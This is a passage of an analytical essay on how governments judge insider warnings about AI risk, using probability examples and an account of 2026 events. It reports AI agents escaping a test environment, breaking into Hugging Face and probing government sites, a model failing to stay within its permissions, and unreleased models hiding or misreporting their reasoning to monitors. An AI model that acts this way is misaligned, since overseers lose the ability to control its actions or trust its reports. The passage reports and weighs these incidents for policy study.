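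Ten signatures on a warning make some errors less likely, such as one engineer misreading a log. An outside tester who uses different tasks provides much stronger evidence. Suppose this tester would confirm a real danger 90% of the time but would repeat a mistake by the laboratory 20% of the time. A confirmation would then multiply the odds of danger by 4.5, raising the probability of danger from 25% to 60%.

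Because insiders share a culture, officials have good reason not to judge a warning by how many insiders agree with it, but that doesn't justify ignoring the test behind the warning. Officials also share a culture. Betts blames the intelligence failure before the October 1973 war largely on people who disregarded signs of attack because those signs contradicted finished reports that played down the chance of war.

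### Disagreement among experts

An official may hear one expert call a model dangerous and another call it ordinary software. Betts observes that leaders without expertise have difficulty judging between experts who disagree. Experts do not broadly agree about advanced AI, though an official may be tempted to wait until they do. Physicists did broadly agree that the Large Hadron Collider was safe, and the laboratory that ran it could point to that agreement when a man in Hawaii sued in 2008 to stop the collider, which he thought might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

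An outside expert's denial is also evidence, and its value depends on what the expert has seen. Suppose an insider's warning has raised an official's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous to 25%, and an outside expert then denies the danger. If the expert has tested the model, and would deny the danger in 80% of harmless cases and 40% of dangerous ones, the estimate should fall to 14%. It should stay at 25% if the expert hasn't seen the model and would deny the danger 80% of the time either way.

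The two experts may also be answering different questions, as security specialists and AI safety researchers were after the July break-ins. The break-ins mattered whichever side was right, so an official would have been wrong to doubt their importance because the two groups disagreed.

### Secret or highly technical evidence

An official who can't examine the evidence can't easily tell a careful source from a careless one. Anyone can claim to have a frightening test result that is too dangerous to publish, so it makes sense to give such a claim less weight than a result others have checked.

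An official who doesn't know how reliable a source is should still give its warning some weight. Suppose the official thinks the source is equally likely to warn in 10% or 30% of harmless cases. The average is 20%, and at that rate a warning raises the official's estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to 33%. The estimate would be 50% if the official knew the rate was 10%, and 25% if the official knew it was 30%, so a warning raises it well above 10% in either case.

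Yaniv and Kleinberger argue that people discount advice partly because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not their adviser's. Secrecy widens this gap. An official without technical training can still narrow it by asking what the previous model scored on the same test, who outside the company has repeated the test, and what result would make the company withdraw the warning.

### The price of believing

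Some warnings are unwelcome because believing them would mean, for example, delaying a product that the economy depends on or paying to replace every hospital's old software. Acting on a warning is also personally risky. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* points out that a policymaker who acts on a warning that proves wrong faces visible consequences, perhaps lost political capital, damaged relationships or a reputation for crying wolf. One who does nothing can usually blame the uncertainty if the warning proves right.

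The expense of acting on a warning is a good reason to want more evidence first, but it doesn't change how likely the warning is to be true. An official who thinks there is a 25% chance of an attack may be right not to disconnect hospital equipment. But telling colleagues that the chance is 5%, because 25% would be awkward to defend, would understate the risk. Hospital managers who hear 5% may skip cheap precautions that 25% would have justified.

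Officials may discount warnings without noticing. Betts cites research suggesting that when decision-makers are uncertain, they tend to deny that their aims conflict. A minister who wants both fast growth in AI and safe hospitals can most easily keep both aims by deciding that the warning is false. A laboratory can make this less tempting by first asking for a small step, such as repeating a test.

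### Discounting without a reason

Psychologists have measured how much people discount advice when most of these reasons are absent. In the usual experiment, someone estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities, sees an adviser's estimate, and may then revise. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

so 0 means ignoring the adviser and 1 means adopting the adviser's figure. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. An official who began at 10%, heard an insider say 50%, and behaved like the average participant would end at about 26%.

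Whether that is too low depends on who knows more. Researchers often treat 0.5 as the rational weight because averaging two equally good estimates usually improves accuracy. In most experiments, the adviser does the same task with the same information as the person being advised. But an insider who has tested an unreleased model knows much more about it than the official, which would justify a weight above 0.5 if the insider were honest.

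Participants gave a weight of 0.48 to advice from advisers who seemed good, 0.37 to advice from those described neutrally, and 0.32 to advice from those who seemed poor. The adviser's apparent quality had a clear independent effect on the weight, but the advice's actual accuracy did not. Officials might therefore give more weight to a persuasive but careless insider than to a careful one with a modest title.

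Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, tested whether people discount advice only because they don't know how good the adviser is. In two experiments, 89 participants judged which way dots were moving on a screen and then saw the answer and confidence of one of seven artificial advisers. The researchers calculated the best possible use of each piece of advice. Participants adjusted to different advisers but still gave their own judgement too much weight, even in the second experiment, where the researchers told them how accurate they and the adviser were. This hurt their performance especially when the adviser was better.

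This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that publishing laboratories' track records will solve the problem. But guessing the direction of dots is very different from judging a warning about hospital networks. Most of the studies in the meta-analysis also used anonymous advice on a computer, from advisers who had nothing to gain. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* defends the participants on similar grounds. They would have earned more by taking more advice, but trusting people too much can be disastrous in everyday life, and they may have brought their caution about it into the experiment.

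One result suggests that officials might discount advice less than the average study participant does. Bailey and colleagues found that people who knew nothing about an adviser's quality moved 55% of the way towards the advice on subjective or uncertain questions, compared with 35% on questions with a definite answer. The danger of an unreleased model is an uncertain question, though officials usually know, or think they know, something about the company giving the warning.

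### When warnings of war persuaded governments

Studies of real warnings are less clear-cut but closer to the situation officials face. *Warning about War* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) examines how the United States, Britain, Germany, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe received warnings about four conflicts: Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. It covers warnings from journalists and charities as well as from analysts and diplomats.

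As in their earlier work, Meyer and Otto don't put most of the blame on political will. They argue that a warning's success depends on the kind of conflict, the political context, and the relationship between the source and the recipient. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) reports that Meyer began by suspecting that other writers had exaggerated how good the ignored warnings were and underestimated how hard it was to know whom to believe.

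The book's chapter on theory, *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy*, separates claims about knowledge, relevance and action. In the hospital case, these might be "This model can take over a hospital network", "Your hospitals are exposed", and "You should pay to disconnect their backups". An official may accept the first and reject the third. Meyer and colleagues therefore don't measure a warning's effect only by whether it led to effective prevention. A laboratory whose warning was ignored should first find out which claim officials rejected, because more test results won't help if they object to the cost of disconnecting the backups.

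The chapter also distinguishes warnings from outside government from those that come from within it. Laboratory staff are insiders at their company but outsiders to government, so they lack the working relationships that a diplomat or an intelligence analyst has. A government testing institute such as AISI can partly make up for this, since its staff can repeat a result and explain it to colleagues. Applying the chapter to AI in this way is an inference from four wars. None involved a company warning about its own product, and four cases can't show how much each factor matters.

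Betts argues that major intelligence failures come mainly from leaders' psychology rather than from analysts missing the evidence, and that leaders often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. He also doubts that reorganising agencies or appointing a devil's advocate would prevent failures, because such remedies either take time that leaders don't have or create new problems. His essay draws on past crises, many of them surprises, so it is much better evidence of how officials wrongly dismiss warnings than of how often they do.

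If Meyer and colleagues are right, a laboratory should work on its relationships with officials and the wording of its warnings. If Betts is right, even a good warning from a trusted source will sometimes fail, so governments need protection that doesn't depend on a leader believing the warning, such as hospital backups that are always offline.

### Whether the 2026 pauses were costly signals

A laboratory or employee can try to keep officials from discounting a warning by sending a costly signal, an act that would be expensive for someone who didn't believe the warning. Kokotajlo did this when he risked nearly $2 million in equity, which he had little reason to do if he thought the danger was hype. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work, and OpenAI also shelved a model.

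Such acts can show that people mean what they say, but sincere people can still be wrong. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a laboratory's managers believe their own warning. If they do, the probability of the danger is 40%, and if they don't, it is 10%, so the overall probability is 25%. The laboratory then pauses its training. If managers who believed the warning would pause training 40% of the time and managers who didn't would pause it 5% of the time, the chance that they are sincere rises to 89%. But the probability of the danger rises only to 37%, and even certainty about their sincerity would raise it only to 40%.

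The 5% is the doubtful figure, because each of the 2026 pauses had other possible explanations. Axios reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), that OpenAI had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. It had just learned that its agents could escape a test environment, and almost any company would stop to repair a security failure that serious. The pause is therefore better evidence that OpenAI doubted its containment than that it saw a jump in ability.

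The two-week pause may also have cost OpenAI little. If a new model would bring in $10 billion a year, delaying it by two weeks costs slightly under $400 million, or about 0.03% of the $1.4 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment. The pause could pay for itself if it made investors value the company even slightly more, though it could also frighten them.

OpenAI's September pause was broader and had no fixed end. It covered training, evaluation and other use of tools by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that the company would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. An open-ended pause is harder to make just for show because nobody knows what it will cost. But OpenAI's agents had been probing government websites, so the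 company also had strong legal and political reasons to stop them, whatever its managers thought about the larger danger.

Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions in tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). This is probably the strongest of the signals, since OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell. But a company that cared only about sales might also have shelved the model, because businesses don't want agents that exceed their instructions. OpenAI could also still sell GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the extra revenue the newer version would have earned.

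Anthropic announced its own pause on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, so it needed to fix those tests anyway. The pause also covered only part of its training.

Both companies kept launching products. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after announcing its pause and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run. An official should treat these launches, too, as evidence of whether managers believed the warning. If managers who believed it would launch a major model so soon 30% of the time, and managers who didn't would 90% of the time, the chance that the managers are sincere falls from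 89% to 73%, and the probability of the danger falls from 37% to 32%.

The companies can reasonably reply that the danger that led them to pause came from agents in training and testing, and that a model with safeguards may be safe to sell while that work stops. A manager who fears AI may also launch because rivals will do so anyway. If that is common, the official can learn little from a launch about what managers believe, and should move back towards 37%. It is also hard for a laboratory to send a convincing signal, because people who believe in the danger will often act the same way as people who don't.

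To be more convincing, a laboratory would have to give up something that fixing a security flaw or following cautious legal advice wouldn't require. For example, it could withdraw its best-selling model while rivals kept selling theirs, and let an outside tester see the results behind the decision.

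## How officials received the warnings of 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off the open market and let outsiders test it. Officials mostly believed the warning that came with the model but had trouble deciding what to do about it. From July, staff and executives at several laboratories gave a different warning, that they could lose control of their systems or that AI would soon improve itself too quickly for people to supervise. More insiders supported this second warning, but the White House was much less willing to believe it.

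### The Mythos warning, March to June

In March Anthropic privately told senior US officials that its then-unreleased model Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. Axios' *AI's looming cyber nightmare* described the briefings and quoted an unpublished blog post in which Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The public learned of Mythos only because a security lapse had left details in an open database.

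The briefing met Grabo's standard because the officials understood it as a warning. But "much more likely" could mean a rise from 1% to 5% or from 20% to 60%, and those two rises would justify very different spending.

In April Anthropic announced Mythos and gave it to more than 40 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so they could fix their systems before attackers had anything similar. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a security executive as saying that Anthropic's people expected such abilities to be widely available in six to 18 months. On 10 April Fortune reported that Mythos had led to an emergency meeting with the chief executives of the major Wall Street banks. Officials in several other countries also met banks to assess the risk.

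American agencies had unequal access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic had briefed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps banks, power plants and other vital services resist hackers. But Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* reported that CISA couldn't use the model. The agency best placed to pass the warning on to power companies therefore had to accept it without testing the model. CISA had also lost more than a third of its staff. CAISI was reportedly testing Mythos, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects secret government networks, was using it even though its parent department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

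Some people doubted Anthropic's motives. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". His remark had no bearing on what Mythos could do. OpenAI was also reportedly planning to give its own advanced cyber system to a small group of partners first, so it was either about to do the same marketing or had apparently reached a similar view of the danger.

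Anthropic also had trouble keeping the model restricted. Users in a private online chat reportedly gained access to it on the day of the announcement, with help from a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. They didn't use it for attacks. The unauthorized access was a good reason to doubt that restricted release would give defenders much time, but not to doubt the warning.

By 20 May many security professionals thought the alarm had gone too far. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Isaac Evans, head of the security firm Semgrep, calls Mythos "a real technical advance" but says that what people knew about its use in the field didn't justify the response. A researcher with early access said that AI had been finding more bugs than anyone could deal with for months, if not years. The harder job was to confirm the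 bugs, rank them and fix them without breaking anything. A former FBI official said that criminals were already very good at their work without AI.

Meanwhile, the White House was considering rules for new models. Kevin Hassett, who directs its National Economic Council, wanted developers to prove their models safe before release, as drug companies must do with new drugs. People close to Silicon Valley objected, and the executive order that followed in early June only invited developers to submit models for a 30-day review. Less than two weeks later the administration banned access to Mythos worldwide and blocked the release of OpenAI's latest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of the month.

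### What outsiders found when they checked

Officials had evidence about the model beyond Anthropic's own account. In tests by Britain's AISI, Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated network in three of ten attempts. In a later round of testing, the count was six of ten. The illustrative indicator list for hospitals set its alarm at five of ten, so only the second result would have triggered it.

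The rise could easily be luck, though, because ten attempts are very few. If AISI's nine successes had been scattered at random over the twenty attempts, at least six would have fallen in the second ten about 18% of the time. But even three in ten is worrying. An attacker with that success rate who tried five similar networks would take over at least one 83% of the time. Real networks may be much harder to take over, since their owners can notice an attack and respond.

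Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws. This is good evidence that the model could find flaws in real software, because Mozilla had little reason to flatter Anthropic and its engineers had to decide that each flaw was worth fixing. It doesn't show how many of the flaws an attacker could have used.

AISLE, an AI security firm, raised the most useful technical challenge. It found that freely downloadable models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. However, AISLE had shown these models the sections of code containing the flaws, whereas Anthropic appears to have pointed Mythos at whole programs. The difference matters because false alarms add up across a whole program. Suppose a program has 10,000 sections and one contains a serious flaw. A small model that always spots the flaw but also flags 5% of harmless sections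 would report about 500 false flaws along with the real one, and somebody would have to check them all.

AISLE's result still suggests that a skilled attacker with good tools could have done much of this without Mythos. Security researchers quoted by Nolan and Insurance Journal similarly say that older models needed more expertise and more careful instructions. On their account, Mythos was a jump mainly because it lowered the skill an attacker would need.

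### Whether the Mythos warning was right

Anthropic was right that the model could find and exploit serious flaws, and people outside the company confirmed this within weeks. Its forecast about attacks is harder to judge. On 11 May Google announced that it had caught a major criminal group using AI to find a previously unknown flaw and planning to exploit it on a mass scale. By December The Wall Street Journal described 2026 as a year of unprecedented cyberattacks, outages and patching. Both reports are consistent with the warning, but neither shows how much AI added to the danger.

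A year without a large attack would have been weak evidence against the warning. Suppose Anthropic meant that the chance of such an attack had risen from 10% to 30%, and an official thought the company was as likely to be right as wrong. If no attack came, the official's confidence in the warning should have fallen only from 50% to 44%.

The practitioners who spoke up in May were probably right that defenders' bottleneck was repairing flaws, but that doesn't make the model less dangerous. If defenders already had more flaws than they could fix, a tool that helped less skilled people find and use those flaws would leave defenders further behind.

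### Whether officials overreacted

Officials responded inconsistently to the warnings. Some wanted controls in April, but the June order was much weaker than Hassett's proposal, and the ban followed almost immediately. Leicht and Phillips-Robins connect the ban with a vulnerability that Anthropic claimed was common to many openly available models. If Anthropic was right, banning one model gave little protection and presumably also stopped defenders from using it.

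The ban lasted no more than a few weeks, and an official could defend it as a short, reversible measure against a danger that nobody fully understood. But the government published no standard for outsiders to judge the decision by, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins suspect that the government's poor relations with Anthropic may have mattered at least as much as safety.

The ban looks like an overreaction, and the most likely reason is that officials had no smaller measure ready. The method of Indications and Warning tries to prevent this by assigning a response to each warning level in advance. By June, disbelief was not the main problem. Even David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and a strong opponent of regulation, conceded that the cyber risks of Mythos were "more on the real side".

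### Warnings of lost control, July to September

After OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind began meeting to discuss what to do. *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times article carried by The Straits Times and based on interviews with a dozen employees, reports that many agreed AI was developing too fast. More than 1,300 computer scientists then called for the industry to slow down and for government to step in, deliberately echoing Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons.

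On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, a financial sacrifice that makes his warning more credible. He cited the Hugging Face break-in but offered no new test result, and he described his decision as "mostly a gradual emotional thing". That explanation is candid and good evidence that he was sincere, but an official cannot check it.

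Colleagues' reactions showed that Coxon wasn't unusual. One wrote in a company chat that he had said "what we've all been saying". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also expressed their fears publicly. These people talk to one another, so they are not independent sources.

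Unlike most of the others, Hubinger gave a probability and a time period. But a 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, so another year without a catastrophe would give officials almost no evidence against his estimate.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay calling for the industry to improve its models more slowly. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported him. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026), Amodei asked for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

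Executives have an obvious reason not to ask for limits on their own products, so the essay is some evidence that Amodei was sincere. But a company loses much less from a slowdown that binds everyone than from slowing down alone, because its rivals can't take its customers. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to go public. They feared that an agreement among themselves might break antitrust law, so they needed government for the most important part of the plan.

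### How Washington replied

On 10 September a reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied, according to New York Times reporters Sanger and Volz. He added that he was concerned about what would happen if the United States did not win in AI. A few days later he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026).

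His reply to the reporter expressed both disbelief in the threat and fear of the consequences of responding to it. Better evidence might overcome the disbelief, but it wouldn't address the fear that a slowdown would give China the lead. Addressing that fear would require an agreement with China or a safety measure that didn't slow American companies.

Sacks called the warnings in Coxon's posts a coordinated media operation "designed to scare the public" into supporting onerous regulation. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, blamed the cybersecurity industry for stirring up fear. Sacks had taken the Mythos warning seriously, so he did not reject every warning from people at AI companies. He may have wanted the kind of outside confirmation that Mythos had received, or he may have found a warning easier to believe when the proposed remedy was repairing software rather than slowing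 AI development.

Other officials believed the warnings but did not fully act on them. Former officials told Sanger and Volz that some people in the administration wanted to do more about AI safety but did not want to cross Trump. Michael Garcia, who left CISA in June, said he had seen technology executives call the president to complain about a possible policy, after which the administration changed or dropped it. More test results wouldn't have helped these officials, because they needed permission to do more.

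Congress was also alarmed but slow to act. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who sits on several AI and cyber security subcommittees, called the Hugging Face break-in "a real warning sign", but said lawmakers had trouble keeping up with AI. AI also affects jobs, defence and much else, so no single committee was responsible for it.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require large developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. But it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and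 involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it. The bill was still in committee in late November.

### The September accord and the talks with China

In late September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord relies mostly on internal and external auditors and that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026) cites a Wall Street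 Journal report of 3 October that Clayton's group would have 120 days to assess the risks and recommend a role for the federal government. Counted from that date, the deadline is the end of January 2027.

The companies met the task force on 3 December and agreed to deadlines under the accord. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce new controls by 31 December. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened at Hugging Face. Each company will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January.

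These measures respond to the July incidents, but they don't limit the pace of development. Each company also hires its own auditor, so officials can't rely on the audit as much as on a test by AISI or CAISI. The accord still shows that a government can act on part of a warning while its leader denies the rest. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) suggest in *The strongest AI bills yet* that, in practice, the administration already approves frontier models before release, although the June order made review voluntary.

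China's government also responded but committed to very little. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reported in its headline that the two leaders had agreed that safety measures were necessary. China called the talks simply the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement.

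Xi's agreement to talk is weak evidence that he believed the warnings. A government that thought them exaggerated might also agree, since talks would commit it to little and could help it learn about American plans. A commitment to let foreign inspectors see a Chinese laboratory's tests would be much stronger evidence, because a government that doubted the danger would have little reason to accept it.

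The incident channel could still be useful. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network, officials in Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack. A quick message explaining the accident could prevent retaliation, whatever either government thinks about the risk of human extinction.

### What insiders said in November

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that he was concerned no one was prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. On 22 November he published OpenAI's perplexity figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) as a first step towards shared safety standards, though he acknowledged that competitors would learn from them.

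Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes the central request, which was for developers to agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and not cross them until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet "a certain concrete milestone". Pachocki thought AI might drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, which could make capabilities grow faster than people's ability to supervise them.

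A government could eventually check whether companies complied with a perplexity limit, unlike a general appeal to slow down. But Pachocki acknowledged that laboratories measure perplexity on different collections of text. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he set no first limit and no date. Even an official who believed the whole essay would not have known what to require of companies immediately.

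Two days later, Mills (2026) published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that unreleased models were far more powerful than public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer thought that such models could be safely released, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

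Outsiders can check part of this. Mills mentions that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Other mathematicians can examine a proof without using the model. But a correct proof would show only that the model is very capable. Checking whether it deceives its monitors requires the test records, which neither the sources nor the companies published.

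The companies' replies make the story somewhat more credible. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the hardest safety work was still ahead. As Mills quotes them, neither disputed that the models were hard to control, although a company with shares to sell would normally want to deny such a story if it could.

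Some lawmakers believed the report immediately. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year (IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*). Casar's request would do more than Schatz's statement to help officials who were still unsure, because members could ask the employees which tests the models had failed and then ask the companies for the records.

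### Congress after the election

Congress may soon find it easier to act. Democrats won the House and the Senate in November, and Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. The Associated Press reports a September survey in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. But some incoming committee leaders are reportedly lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take over some of their work. They may believe the warnings and still prefer to handle them in their own committees.

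By early December there were three serious bills on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues explain that all of them would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before release and rely on independent organisations for testing.
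- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require people to oversee AI research.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei and Pachocki asked for, and it is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Most of it would take effect 18 months after it became law. If time horizons double every four months, they would grow about 23-fold in that time. The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but that power would leave the government with the same choice it faced in June, which was to impose a ban or do nothing.

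None of these bills had passed, and the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas would reach a final law. Senator Bernie Sanders, who calls AI development a national emergency, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability. Other members of Congress want little more than incident reports. Members agree that there is a danger but disagree about how large it is, which may be one reason the warning has not led to a law.

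### The December warning about encryption

American agencies responded much more readily to a third warning. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reported that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that put existing systems at risk. On 2 December the NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to move faster to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, which may one day break many of today's codes.

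The government did not identify the companies or the weaknesses. Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards two days earlier, but a US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery (Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*). Soghoian's understanding in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) is that the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret, and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke. The public had only rumours and the word of the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

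The agencies also said in a joint statement on the NSA website that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. This is consistent with asking for immediate action, because spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them later. If replacing the old encryption takes four years, a secret sent just before the replacement that must last ten years has to stay safe until year 14. It would be exposed if someone found a way to break the old encryption in year 12.

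Believing this warning committed the government to relatively little new work, because it had already decided to replace the encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, mention a June executive order that gave agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. The companies' disclosures changed only the timetable. Officials would have been right to speed up even if the discoveries had turned out to be minor, since quantum computers were a threat anyway.

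### The sceptics' case

Sceptics of the later warnings doubt the companies' motives and the independence of their staff. They can also reasonably argue that the incidents so far did limited harm and that ordinary security measures could have prevented the worst of them, while a slowdown would certainly have drawbacks and might leave China ahead.

The sceptics can also point to the government's ban on Mythos in June. It came within months of officials believing an insider's warning about the model, and was apparently imposed over a flaw that other models shared. If governments respond this way to warnings they believe, there is some reason to make them harder to convince.

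Their argument is strongest against the estimates of catastrophe. Hubinger did not derive his figure from a measurement that someone else could repeat. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", but he didn't define what would count as going that badly. An official can't tell whether the two men agree, because they may be describing different outcomes. Many computer scientists think such warnings are inflated.

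The argument is weaker against the staff who spoke out. Coxon gave up equity, and many of the others had little to gain from more government rules. Alarm also does not always help a company's share price. Anthropic went public in the autumn, and its shares first fell below their offer price on the morning Axios published the November report. The fall may have had other causes, but it is hard to see how employees would have helped sales by telling a reporter that the next product was too dangerous to release.

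A race with China is a reason for America not to slow down alone, but it has no bearing on whether American companies can control their models. If they can't, winning the race may be of little benefit. Sceptics who say that China would win if America slowed down may also be making the wrong argument.

### Why officials treated the warnings differently

The table compares the three warnings from the point of view of an American official.

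| | Mythos, from March | Lost control and self-improvement, from July | Encryption, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who warned | Anthropic, then companies with early access | Staff, executives and more than 1,300 computer scientists | Several AI companies, in private |
| What others could check | The model's hacking ability, through tests and repaired software | The July incidents, but not the tests of unreleased models | Little in public, though the government had the disclosures |
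| How near the harm was | Months | Small incidents had happened; nobody knew about a catastrophe | Not immediate, but data stolen now might be readable later |
| What the warning asked for | Repairs and restricted access | Slower development in every company and country | A faster move to new encryption |
| Cost of acting | Moderate, mostly for software makers | Very high, with a possible advantage to China | Substantial, but already planned |
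| US response | A voluntary review, then a short ban | A voluntary accord, talks with China and several bills | Immediate instructions to operators of secret networks |

The warning about Mythos was easier for outsiders to test than the warnings of lost control, and it concerned a nearer harm with a more affordable remedy. Because it differed in all three ways, it is hard to tell which of them persuaded officials.

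Agencies acted at once on the encryption warning, even though the public couldn't check it and the harm wasn't immediate. This suggests that a warning doesn't need public proof if government experts can judge it privately, as the NSA presumably did. Officials also seem much more likely to act on a warning if it calls for something they already intended to do. These are only guesses, because there are just three cases.

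The response to the warnings about losing control of AI fits the same guess. Staff and executives asked for slower development, stronger controls, outside evaluators and international cooperation. By December the government had obtained promises of controls and auditors and had opened talks with China. The promises required little sacrifice, and the talks almost none. The government had done nothing to slow development, the request that required the most sacrifice and the one that rests on evidence only the companies can see.

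## Deciding whether to act before there is proof

An official who can't see a laboratory's evidence still has to choose between acting and waiting. Weather forecasters and economists use the cost-loss rule for choices like this. A precaution costs C, the event it guards against would cause a loss L, and the precaution would avert a share e of that loss. If the event has probability p, the official expects to lose pL by doing nothing and C + (1 − e)pL by taking the precaution. The precaution is worthwhile when the second amount is smaller, which means when

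p > C / (eL)

Suppose hospitals can protect their backups for $2 billion, a national wave of AI attacks would cost $50 billion, and protected backups would halve the damage. Protecting them is then worth the money if the probability of such a wave is above 2/(0.5 × 50), or 8%. A warning with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise an official's estimate from 4% to 11%, which is enough to justify protecting the backups even though the official would still think an attack very unlikely.

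### What one warning can justify

The same warning would not justify a ban. The table applies the rule to four steps, using invented costs and the same $50 billion loss.

| Step | Cost | Share of loss averted | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell hospitals to install overdue updates | $0.2 billion | 10% | 4% |
| Protect hospitals' backups | $2 billion | 50% | 8% |
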